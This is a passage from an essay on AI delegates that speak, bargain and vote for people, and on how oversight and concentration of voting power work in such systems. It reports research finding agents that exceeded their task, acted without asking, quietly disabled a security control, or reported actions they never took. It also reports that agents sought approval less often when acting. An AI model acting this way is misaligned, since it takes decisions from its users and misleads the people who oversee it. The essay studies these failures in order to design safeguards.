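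Low and Duys make a more modest case in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They want to send AI delegates to meetings that most people never attend, such as a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase, without replacing anyone who already attends. Even a mediocre delegate could be an improvement for people who would otherwise have no say. The risk is that a committee that hears from a hundred mediocre delegates will appear to have consulted a hundred people.

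### From interview to correction

Low and Duys helped build Habermolt, a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user, stores what it learns in a profile, acts on the profile, reports what it did and lets the user correct it.

The interview can change the view it is supposed to record. Low and Duys give the example of a debate about banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban after answering questions about children's mental health, but against it after being asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If a delegate for someone near the depot asked only "How much would you want?", it would learn a price and might never hear about the dark garden.

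The delegate then decides what to keep. Habermolt's profiles are plain text, which users can read and edit, but nobody can trace which sentence led to which action. A line such as "Values economic growth" might have started as a passing remark about jobs, and a year later it could lead the delegate to side with the developer on the user's behalf.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, catalogued what goes wrong when agents act and report back. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures, which they sorted into 23 types. Users complained about agents that ignored explicit instructions, went beyond the task or did something consequential without asking. In about 10 percent of the descriptions, the agent had reported an action that it never took. (The posts lean towards programmers and bad experiences, so they don't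 show how often agents fail.)

Users can correct an agent's failures only if they notice them. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate types of failure, and the types they considered most serious were generally the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). For example, flattery is obvious in a conversation, but users may see no sign that an agent has switched off a security control.

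### What faithful representation means

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a delegate is faithful if it leads to the same collective outcome as the person's own participation would have. The paper rejects the test of whether the delegate does exactly what its user would have done. It considers that test too strict, because a delegate may word things differently without affecting the outcome, but also too lenient, because small differences in behaviour can grow over several rounds of discussion.

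In simplified form, the delegate's shortfall is

max over rules τ of | V(person, τ) − V(delegate, τ) |

Here τ is a rule the group might use to decide, and V is the expected value of the outcome. A perfect delegate has a shortfall of zero under every rule the designer considers.

The test's result depends heavily on the choice of rules. Suppose the neighbourhood votes on the flat payment of $3,000, and the delegate of a family by the gate votes yes by mistake. The offer passes by 81 to 19 instead of 80 to 20. Because the outcome is the same, the delegate counts as faithful under this test, although it voted for something that costs the family $37,000. If the neighbourhood instead paid each household what it claimed, and the delegate claimed $2,000, the same misunderstanding would cost the family $38,000 and the test would detect it. A designer should therefore include some rules under which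 one person's input changes the outcome. Otherwise, delegates could represent minorities carelessly without affecting the score, because minorities usually lose the vote anyway.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this idea on data from 1,662 group discussions involving the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. They trained language models to write the criticism that each participant would have made of the group's draft statement, and gave the mediator these texts in place of the real ones. The revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as those based on the real criticism, even when the models replaced everyone's criticism. Models without this training did clearly worse.

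This finding is encouraging but narrow. People still wrote their own opinions at the start, and another AI model estimated how much they would have liked the result. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which made it easier to replace one person without changing the result. Jarrett and colleagues built the delegates to simulate deliberations and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

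The definition assumes that the delegate should do what the person would have done. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) argues that designers should also consider AI representatives that act as trustees, pursuing a person's best interests even when these differ from her immediate preferences. A trustee might accept the depot for a household that would have refused, because it expects the family to get used to the noise and enjoy the money. Even if the trustee were right, the household would no longer make the final decision.

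### How well AI can predict one person

The best-known result in favour of AI delegates comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents got fewer than 85 percent of the answers right, because people contradict themselves when they retake the survey. Agents that knew only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70 percent on the same measure.

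Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a broader test and got much weaker results. They built AI copies of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. Then they gave the people and their copies 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error, expressed as a share of the answer scale:

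| What the AI model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The long profiles barely improved accuracy over demographics. They did better at telling people apart, which the correlation measures, but 0.20 is still low.

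High average accuracy can hide poor representation when most people are alike. A delegate company might report $2,000 of harm for every household near the depot. It would be right about 80 of them, and its average error would be $3,100. On a scale from zero to $40,000, that is 92 percent accuracy, but the company would be wrong by $38,000 about each family by the gate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes that, on personality questionnaires, low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

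The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, while Park and colleagues calculated correlations across one person's answers to many questions. A model can do well on the second measure by giving popular answers. A two-hour conversation may also reveal more about a person than answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, and newer models may make better use of either. For someone choosing a delegate for a dispute with her neighbours, the first measure still matters most, because it tests whether the delegate can distinguish her views from theirs.

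Errors can also build up within particular groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two AI models predict how real survey respondents voted in three American presidential elections, using facts such as age, education and ideology. The predictions were right for about 85 percent of individuals, but the predicted vote share of some groups was off by 10 points or more. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because a majority vote cannot remove a mistake the model makes every time. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving education out of the profile reduced the largest error among education groups by 64 percent, but leaving out race increased the average error among racial groups.

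These models had no interview to work from, so the experiment shows what a delegate might fall back on when it has little information about its user's view of an issue, as was often the case on Habermolt.

### What the delegates did on Habermolt

By May 2026, when *Habermolt* appeared, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each user decides how often their agent wakes up. When it does, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its profile of the user good enough. It then writes an opinion, ranks the group's candidate statements and may propose one of its own, all without contacting the user. The user can instead choose a deliberation and have the agent interview them on the topic first.

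The researchers used software to score how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with texts of nearly the same meaning scoring close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions opened with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747.

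This suggests that the agents filled gaps in their knowledge with the opinions a language model tends to produce on the subject. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who make time for an interview may already have more distinctive views. Longer profiles did not help, and if anything, agents with them wrote slightly more typical opinions. A thousand words about someone's career and hobbies may reveal nothing about their views on night lorries, and a few questions on the subject could be more useful.

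The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the agents' rankings. If somebody adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of every absent agent's ranking until that agent next runs. Meanwhile, the user counts as mildly in favour of a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

The researchers compared this procedure with nine other ways of producing a statement, and found that representative statements tended to be vague. They used two AI judges, which compared each statement with an ordinary AI summary in the light of the agents' profiles and opinions. They also scored how actionable it was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy:

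| Method | Preferred to the ordinary summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Actionable, out of 5 (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

As with the Habermas Machine, a vague statement may win because it gives people little to object to. It is uncertain how much representativeness the specific statements lose, since the first judge saw a large loss and the second saw hardly any. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and no users judged the statements.

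### Who corrects the delegate?

Habermolt lets users edit everything their agents write, at any time, and recalculates the group's result immediately. Of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome doesn't affect their lives. Low and Duys had treated correction as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part. Higher stakes would probably bring more people back to check, but people who delegated because they had no time still won't have time to supervise.

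Users made few corrections. They softened claims that were too strong, for instance changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and added considerations the agent had left out. One complained of not understanding the text at all. Some of these problems probably arose because the operator had instructed agents to state a clear position and never to write "however" or present both sides. These instructions were meant to prevent bland opinions, but they may have made moderate people sound more extreme than they were.

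Asking the agent to try again did not always work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

Correcting the profile changes what the agent does next, but not what it has already said in other deliberations. The user would have to find and fix those statements one by one, and a more active agent leaves more of them to fix. The site also can't tell whether the old statements were wrong from the start because the agent misunderstood the user, or became outdated because she changed her mind.

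### Better delegates and worse ones

Nothing on Habermolt cost its users money. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them $100 and let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone to approve a purchase. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the real goods and exchanged them. (Anthropic adds that it does not think companies should deploy agents this way.)

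Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

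People did not notice the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. They rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. When they answered, they could compare their results from all four markets, which a customer normally could not do.

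Perhaps the participants cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars. They were also a small group of volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and using money their employer had given them. The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence for how the public would feel, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. At the depot, a gap of the same proportion would be hard to ignore. The sellers' $2.68 was about 13 percent of the average price, and 13 percent of a $40,000 payment is over $5,000.

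Careful instructions did not make much difference either. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better results once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users with weaker agents lose money to users with stronger ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, weaker models were more likely to sign contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. A town could give every household the same delegate, but customers of private companies would need a better way to compare delegates than satisfaction surveys. For example, an inspector could run the same negotiation with different delegates and publish the prices they got.

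The agents also made stranger mistakes. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another claimed in conversation to have just moved house. The first agent seems to have understood its user's taste very well but not known that he already had that snowboard, which it could have learned by asking one question.

### One check a week

Suppose a delegate takes 40 actions a week for its user, such as messages, bids and opinions, and misrepresents her in 5 percent of them, or two a week. She checks one action every week, chosen at random. Each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an error, so she waits 20 weeks on average to find one. By then the delegate has taken 800 actions and made about 40 errors. The chance that she finds no error in a whole year is 0.95⁵², or about 7 percent.

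She is formally in charge, because she can see the whole record and has the right to correct anything. But after three months of checks that find no problems, she may reasonably conclude that the delegate is reliable.

Every week, Habermolt uses an AI model to score the delegate's unreviewed actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and emails her the one with the highest score. Suppose each error is ten times as likely as each sound action to get the highest score. The two errors then have a combined weight of 20, against 38 for the sound actions, so the email shows her an error 20/58 = 34 percent of the time. Her average wait to see an error falls from 20 weeks to about 3. She still never sees about five out of six errors, although correcting one may prevent others like it.

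Scoring each action against a stored profile, as Habermolt does, can catch a delegate that departs from the profile, but not a profile that was wrong from the start. If the interview wrongly recorded that the family doesn't mind noise, an opinion welcoming lorries will look safe. Occasional random checks are therefore still worthwhile.

Approval thresholds differ in that they stop an action before it takes effect. Suppose 4 of the 40 weekly actions would commit the user to something, such as accepting an offer. At the same error rate, the delegate makes a bad commitment every five weeks on average. If the user must approve all four and catches 80 percent of the bad ones, one gets through every 25 weeks. She reads four proposals a week instead of 40. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) supports requiring approval at this point, because handing a decision to someone else is most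 effective before the agent has made a commitment.

The delegate has to recognise which actions need approval. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that it act alone only if

Pr(the action is within its authority) ≥ α(R)

where R measures how serious the action is and α never falls as R rises. The required confidence might be 80 percent for a $10 purchase and 99 percent for a contract. The rule is sensible if the delegate estimates its own authority well.

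*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on everyday tasks, such as clearing out a downloads folder, where the agent should sometimes ask the user before acting. The models judged a proposed action in one setting and did the task themselves in another. Every model asked less often when doing the task, and one went from asking in 47.5 percent of cases to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a model's caution when judging an action is evidently a poor guide to how often it will ask when doing the task.

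The models did much better when a written policy specified which actions needed permission. The three that Pochampally tested this way made the right choice at least 97 percent of the time. An instruction like "ask before accepting any payment for the depot" is therefore much safer than "ask about anything important". *Designing for Doubt* (2026) likewise recommends that a policy define which actions count as high-impact, instead of leaving that to the model. It adds that a request for approval should name the action and its effects. In Pochampally's tests, when the agent simply asked for permission, it nearly always went ahead after a plain "yes", but when it asked about timing, it did so only a third of the time.

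A spending limit caps the damage from an error but doesn't find the error. With a limit of $50 per action, two errors a week cost the user at most $100. The loss could reach $2,000 over the 20 weeks that a random checker waits on average, compared with about $300 over the 3 weeks with risk-ranked review. A weekly limit also helps if another agent tricks the delegate and the error rate jumps.

| Safeguard | What the user reads each week | Effect in the example |
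|---|---|---|
| Random check | 1 action | She first sees an error after 20 weeks, on average |
| Risk-ranked check | 1 action | She first sees an error after about 3 weeks |
| Approval of commitments | 4 proposals | A bad commitment gets through every 25 weeks instead of every 5 |
| Limit of $50 per action | Nothing | Errors continue but cost at most $100 a week |

Votes and opinions have no price, so a spending limit does not restrict how an AI delegate votes or what opinions it gives. A household selling its consent can set minimum terms instead of a spending limit, such as no deal below $40,000 and no lorries after midnight.

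### Which decisions people can hand over

Small trades are the easiest to delegate. A user can set the prices and limits in advance, and most mistakes cost little because she can resell something she didn't want, such as a snowboard. She is still the final decision-maker in a reasonable sense, because she chose the limits and can stop at any time. Her main risk is that a weak delegate will lose a little money on every deal without her noticing.

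Having an AI delegate speak for someone in a discussion carries risks even when nothing binding is decided. Habermolt's agents tended to sound alike, and their users rarely checked them. Briefly interviewing each person on the topic would help, as would a label telling readers whether the person has seen the opinion. A council could then give more weight to opinions that residents had approved, and would not treat a hundred generated texts as statements from a hundred residents.

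People should cast their own votes for now. Current evidence does not show that a delegate can reliably distinguish a voter's views from her neighbours', and she cannot reverse a vote once the result has taken effect. Low and Duys acknowledge the further objection that predicting someone's preferences does not give a delegate a mandate to act for her. AI can still save her most of the reading. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model recommended the same party as a method based on expert surveys for just under 70 percent of respondents. A voter can ignore a bad recommendation, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions affect the opinions people express even when they keep final approval.

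For the depot, this suggests that the delegates could study the plans, negotiate and bring back an offer, and each household could then read the terms and sign or refuse. If reading and deciding takes each household half an hour, valued at $30 an hour, the whole neighbourhood uses $1,500 worth of time to secure a surplus of $90,000. People can easily spare the time to decide for themselves when a decision is this large and comes up once in twenty years.

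Some households will still not answer, because someone is in hospital, is on holiday or doesn't open the message. If each household has a 98 percent chance of answering in time, the chance that all hundred answer is 13 percent. Treating silence as consent would let the delegates decide for the people who were not watching them. A household could instead write an instruction beforehand, for example that the delegate may sign without an answer only if the payment is at least $40,000 and the lorries stop at midnight. The delegate then has to check two facts, which current models do well, and the household has already chosen the terms it would accept. If a household leaves no instruction, its silence would have to count as a refusal, and the neighbourhood might lose the deal because one family was away.

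## How decentralised decision systems become concentrated

When a depot is proposed only once in twenty years, each household can reasonably read and sign its own terms. In a political party or an online organisation that votes every week, most members can't keep up, so many groups let members lend their votes to somebody who can. Everyone keeps the same formal rights, but a handful of people, platforms or AI models may end up deciding most questions.

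### Votes on loan

In a liquid democracy, each member can vote on a question directly or pass their vote to another member. The recipient can pass on their own vote along with all those they have received, and anyone can take back their own vote at any time. Germany's Pirate Party ran the largest online experiment with this system, using software called LiquidFeedback. Members could pass on their vote for everything, for one subject area or for a single issue, and could see how everyone else had voted.

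*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyses the party's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users and almost half a million votes. Most voters received no delegations, and only 38 ever voted with more than 100. The distribution became more unequal over time. Early on, members often delegated to each other on different subjects, but later they delegated mostly to a few "super-voters" who did not delegate back. Shared opinions explain little of this, since members had agreed with their future delegate on 61 percent of proposals before delegating, compared with 51 percent for two random members.

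The super-voters changed fewer results than their voting power would suggest. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9 percent of the results stayed the same. Super-voters also reversed only about a third of the results they had enough votes to reverse. The researchers think super-voters held back because their votes were public and their backers could withdraw their delegated votes at once.

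Delegates also approved a larger share of proposals than experienced members did. As members gained experience, their approval rate in votes they cast themselves fell from about 80 percent to below 50 percent, but it settled at about 70 percent when the count included votes that delegates cast for them. The party typically required a two-thirds majority, so Kling and colleagues credit delegates with preventing a standstill. Delegates may also have approved proposals that their backers would have rejected.

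*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts that super-voters behaved responsibly but argues that a more even spread of power would still be desirable. Kling and colleagues themselves see no reason to assume that this restraint would last. Suspicion of super-voters also reduced participation, as many members stopped using the system after a debate about whether such voters made it undemocratic.

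### Counting the people who can decide

Suppose a group has 1,000 voters, and 600 of them delegate to five people, who hold 200, 150, 100, 80 and 70 votes. The other 400 vote for themselves. If everyone takes part, a majority is 501 votes. The three largest delegates together have only 450, but the four largest have 530, which is a majority.

If only 100 of the other 400 vote, the total falls to 700 and a majority is 351. The three largest delegates can then form a majority, and the two largest fall one vote short. Lower turnout among the others makes the delegates more powerful even though they hold the same number of votes.

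One can measure concentration by counting the smallest number of voters who could form a majority together. If p₁ is the largest share of the vote, p₂ the next largest and so on, the count is

N = the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ > 1/2

Researchers who study cryptocurrencies call this the Nakamoto coefficient. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the decision rule. If the group needed two-thirds of 1,000 votes, all five delegates together would be 67 votes short. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) adds that the count leaves out everyone outside the smallest winning group. In the example, the count would be four whether the remaining 470 votes belonged to 470 people or to six people with about 78 each.

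The number of votes someone holds can also be a poor guide to their influence. If three delegates hold 5, 4 and 1 votes and a majority is 6, the largest can win with either of the others, but those two cannot win without the largest. The delegate with 4 votes therefore has no more influence than the delegate with 1. Finally, the count includes every account as a separate decision-maker. If one person secretly runs four accounts that together hold a majority, the true count is one. The count also does not reflect whether delegates agree, though four who always disagree will never use their joint majority.

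### Organisations run by token votes

Votes are much more concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online body whose members vote on how to manage its money or software, often through programs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Each token normally carries one vote and anyone can buy tokens, so a person who buys a thousand tokens gets a thousand votes.

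*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 DAOs with data on delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held 41.6 percent of the delegated votes, the two largest held a majority, and the ten largest held 97.8 percent. Turnout on recent proposals was only about 4.3 percent of all tokens. Many DAOs have a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a decision to be valid. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates held enough votes to reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone.

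These figures describe what delegates could do. A delegate who meets the quorum may still lose the vote, and Madhwal and colleagues found no evidence on whether large delegates act together. The DAOs with the most valuable tokens had more delegates, but their votes were not clearly less concentrated, so signing up more delegates evidently does not spread the votes by itself.

Delegation explains only part of the concentration of voting power, because token holdings are unequal before anyone delegates. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) compared the ten largest voters' share of voting power in each of 48 DAOs with and without delegation. Delegation made a negligible difference in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow it. It raised the top ten's share by more than 5 percentage points in a fifth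 of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin.

Pahari and colleagues also found that a rule meant to prevent hostile takeovers had concentrated votes. They cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, somebody bought tokens, voted immediately and emptied the treasury. To prevent this, some DAOs give votes only to people who lock up their tokens for a time, and none of these DAOs has suffered this kind of attack. In Curve, however, holders must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many let a company called Convex lock their tokens for them. Convex keeps the votes and gives them a substitute token that pays most of the profit and can be sold at any time. Convex now has 53 percent of the votes in Curve, and a similar company has 65 percent in a DAO called Balancer, so one company holds a majority in each. The holders gave up their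 votes voluntarily because they cared more about being able to sell than about voting.

### AI voters in Arbitrum

AI voters are an obvious remedy for low turnout, and the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has tried them. In September 2024, it lent the voting power of 7 million of its own tokens for one year to Event Horizon, a project that promised to give small holders more influence. For the first six months, only 10 to 15 people took part in each vote. Event Horizon then introduced AI agents that learned a user's preferences from a few questions in less than two minutes, and it had about 150 voters within two weeks.

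L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the experiment, objected that the DAO had never approved the switch to AI. It also pointed out that the new agents were all steering a single block of votes. If the block followed its majority, somebody with 76 fake accounts out of 150 could have cast all 7 million votes. This was a realistic worry, because Event Horizon had recently had an incident with fake accounts and admitted it could not be certain that each agent belonged to a different person. Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and its block was likely to decide it. That would have made the experiment safer, but the pool would then have added to turnout without influencing the contentious votes it could have decided.

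The DAO voted to reduce the loan to 100,000 tokens, and the other 6.9 million went back to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. The same thread shows that the pool's own participants had backed the reduction by 189 votes out of 218. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the loan ran out around September 2025 and the DAO did not renew it.

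A personal agent that votes with its user's own tokens would avoid the single block. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes such a plan, which Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in February 2026. But a large holder's agent would still have more votes than a small holder's, and the agents might share an operator. In the example with 1,000 voters, suppose the 400 people without a delegate all use AI from one company. Turnout would be 100%, but the company could form a majority with only the largest human delegate.

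### Do caps and expiry dates help?

The table applies the two most common remedies to the same example.

| Situation | Votes cast | Majority | Fewest who can form it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 vote | 1,000 | 501 | 4 |
| 300 of those without a delegate stay at home | 700 | 351 | 3 |
| The same, but no delegate may hold more than 50 votes | 700 | 351 | 8 |
| The same as the second row, but half of each delegate's votes expire | 400 | 201 | 3 |
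| One company's AI votes for the 400 without a delegate | 1,000 | 501 | 2 |

A cap on delegated votes looks effective here, assuming the 600 people find other delegates for the votes above the limit. But a cap works only if the group knows who its members are. Otherwise, a DAO delegate with 200 votes could open four accounts and hold 50 in each. Only 2 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied check people's identities. In one of them, Goldfinch, the holders who have registered to vote own just 0.43 percent of the issued tokens, so a check that makes the cap enforceable may also drive voters away. A town that already has an electoral roll could enforce a cap much more easily.

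The Arbitrum vote shows that a group can limit one powerful voter, but that voter was a newcomer using votes that belonged to the DAO. The largest holders had little to lose from the limit, and they would have more reason to oppose one that applied to them.

Expiry dates force people to reconsider delegations they may have forgotten. In the table, however, expiry leaves the count at three, because people whose delegations lapse do not vote for themselves and the total shrinks too. Expiry dates therefore work best for a large loan that a whole group will notice, like the one to Event Horizon. Two of the 48 DAOs go further and elect seven-person councils for six-month terms. Each member has one vote, so a majority always requires four members, however popular any one of them is.

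Another remedy is to let people split their votes among several delegates. The 0x Protocol was the only DAO in the sample that allowed this, and the only one where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones. Pahari and colleagues recommend vote splitting for all DAOs, but a single case is weak evidence.

### Who runs the marketplace

Even a household that never lends its vote may depend on the company whose platform its AI delegate uses, for example to find an acoustic engineer or check who is behind an offer. In an open market, any agent can contact any other through shared technical standards, much as any browser can open any website. In a closed market, one company decides which agents may take part and on what terms, as with today's app stores. For instance, the basic AI agents that Meta offered to businesses in March 2025 were available only to people on Meta's own platforms.

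The operator of a closed market can keep out fraudsters, collect ratings and compensate users for an agent's mistakes, but it can also charge businesses for entry, sell the top places in the search results and shut out a rival's agents. An open market makes it easier to switch, but companies and governments have to agree on standards, and no single operator is responsible for security. Shahidi and colleagues expect much to depend on whether agents operate within one platform or across several.

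Open standards for messages may not be enough, because agents also need a way to find each other and decide whom to trust. Searchers prefer the directory with the most businesses, and businesses prefer the one with the most searchers, so the largest directory tends to grow. Identity checks are expensive to set up but cheap to repeat, and everyone prefers a certificate that others already accept, which favours established providers. Reviews discourage switching, because an engineer with 2,000 good reviews on one platform starts with none on another. The web also became concentrated. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) recalls that its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, described it as a place where nobody needed permission to publish, whereas a few companies now set the terms for most users.

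The operator of a directory could have more influence over AI agents than a search engine has over people. If delegates tend to accept the first proposal they receive, as agents did in Microsoft's simulated market, the order of the list determines many of the deals. Control over that order is a form of agenda power, although every household remains free to refuse.

DAOs recently found out what happens when a shared platform closes. Tally ran a voting website for more than 500 blockchain projects, according to *Lessons Learned*, and shut down in March 2026. In its closing notice, Tally explained that it had never collected contact details for many of the teams using the site, so it could only hope that they would see the post. ENS, a DAO that used Tally, had a replacement ready. Its contractor blockful had built a second voting website even though the DAO had declined to pay for one. At Arbitrum,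 Dennison, in *End of Arbitrum Support on Tally*, complained that the foundation had backed out of a deal to license Tally's software and make it free for everyone, and was building its own instead. (Both writers have an interest in the matter, since blockful sells such services and Dennison worked for Tally.)

These replacements were possible because blockchain votes and delegations are public records, which any new website can read. This is good evidence that interoperability helps people cope with the loss of a platform, but it is less clear that it keeps the market competitive. *Lessons Learned* argues for open data standards, but also reports that Tally's closure strengthened its rival Agora, whose platform serves organisations that together have more than $30 billion. Snapshot has 96 percent of the market for votes held outside the blockchain.

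A household's delegate is harder to replace than a voting website, because the operator stores what the delegate has learned about the household. Portable profiles would help, because a household could take a plain-text profile to another company, along with any instructions about lorries after midnight. But the new company's model may interpret the profile differently, so the household would have to check the new delegate's work as carefully as it once checked the old one's. Good reviews would be even harder to move, because the new platform would have to trust that they are genuine.

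### Many delegates, one model

The households could use delegates from ten companies on an open network and still depend on one AI model. The delegates may then make the same mistakes, and an update to the model can change what all of them do on the same day.

Suppose 10 million people each have an AI delegate, and 60 percent of the delegates run on one model. A proposal is about to lose by 49 to 51 percent. The provider then updates the model, and 4 percent of its 6 million delegates switch from no to yes. These 240,000 votes carry the proposal by 51.4 to 48.6 percent, and this can happen without anyone at the provider intending it or having heard of the proposal. If 240,000 people had changed their minds independently, each equally likely to switch to yes or to no, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the yes vote would typically have moved by only about 500.

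Tests that compare an AI voter with the final result can miss this danger. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested one AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. Its choices closely matched the actual outcomes, but this may be partly because it received data on how the voting had developed and how token prices moved in the days around the vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that language models can already approximate the median voter.

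But a personal delegate that votes like the median voter is a bad one for anyone in the minority. Suppose 600 members favour a proposal, 400 oppose it, and the rules require a two-thirds majority. If the members vote themselves, it fails. If every member has a delegate that votes like the median member, it passes by 1,000 to 0. Capponi and colleagues also gave their AI voter a single goal, the long-term growth of the organisation, which is reasonable for one adviser but would be a strange goal to give every member's delegate.

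A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors undo the benefit of large numbers. Let ρ be the correlation between two delegates' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If all n delegates are equally accurate, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent delegates. With 1,000 delegates and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about 10. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2.

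The usual proposal is to use several providers. Suppose the errors of delegates running on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. A group of 1,000 such delegates is then worth about 2 independent ones. Dividing the group equally among five models raises that number to about 10 if the errors of different models are unrelated, but only to about 3 if they have a correlation of 0.3. The benefit depends on how differently the models behave, and companies that train on similar text with similar methods may produce similar models.

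The similar opinions on Habermolt and the slants that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in nine language models suggest that different models share some tendencies. Neither result measures how often delegates on different models would make the same mistake about the same person. A town would need to know that rate before relying on several providers for protection.

Having several providers would still limit the damage from a single update. In the example, if the model ran 10 percent of the delegates instead of 60, the same change would move 40,000 votes, and the proposal would still lose. A town could also require providers to rerun recent votes on a new model before switching to it, and to ask each user whose delegate would have voted differently whether they had changed their mind. In the example, this might mean contacting 240,000 people.

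## Enforcing agreements without one ruler

A hundred households may understand and sign a contract with a developer, who may still break it a year later by sending lorries past their homes at two in the morning. By then the depot has been built, and the households can no longer refuse it. Easier bargaining does not solve this problem and could make it worse, because people will make many more promises than anyone can check.

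For the promise to hold, somebody has to notice the lorries, decide whether they broke the contract, and make the developer pay. The simplest arrangement is for the town council to do all three. But a council that can close a depot over a broken promise can also close one because the mayor dislikes its owner. Central power therefore tends to return during enforcement, even in a scheme that kept it out of the bargaining. How much returns depends on how tempting it is to cheat.

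### Five firms in a race

Suppose five firms are developing a risky technology, and each must decide whether to slow down. Their payoffs are in billions of dollars, with the cost of possible accidents already subtracted. If all five slow down, each gets 10. A firm that races gets 6, whatever the others do. A firm that slows down while any other firm races gets 0, because it loses its customers and an accident may happen anyway.

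All five firms would do better by slowing down together, which yields 50 in total instead of 30, but a firm that slows down gets nothing if any other races. If p is the chance that all four others slow down, a firm expects 10p from slowing and 6 from racing, so slowing is the better choice only if p > 0.6. A firm that is 90 percent confident in each of the others, and treats their decisions as independent, calculates p as 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and slows down. At 85 percent confidence, p is only 0.522 and the firm races. It needs about 88 percent confidence to slow down, and with twenty firms it would need about 97 percent. Mild doubts can therefore make every firm worse off, because all five race if each is only 85 percent confident in the others.

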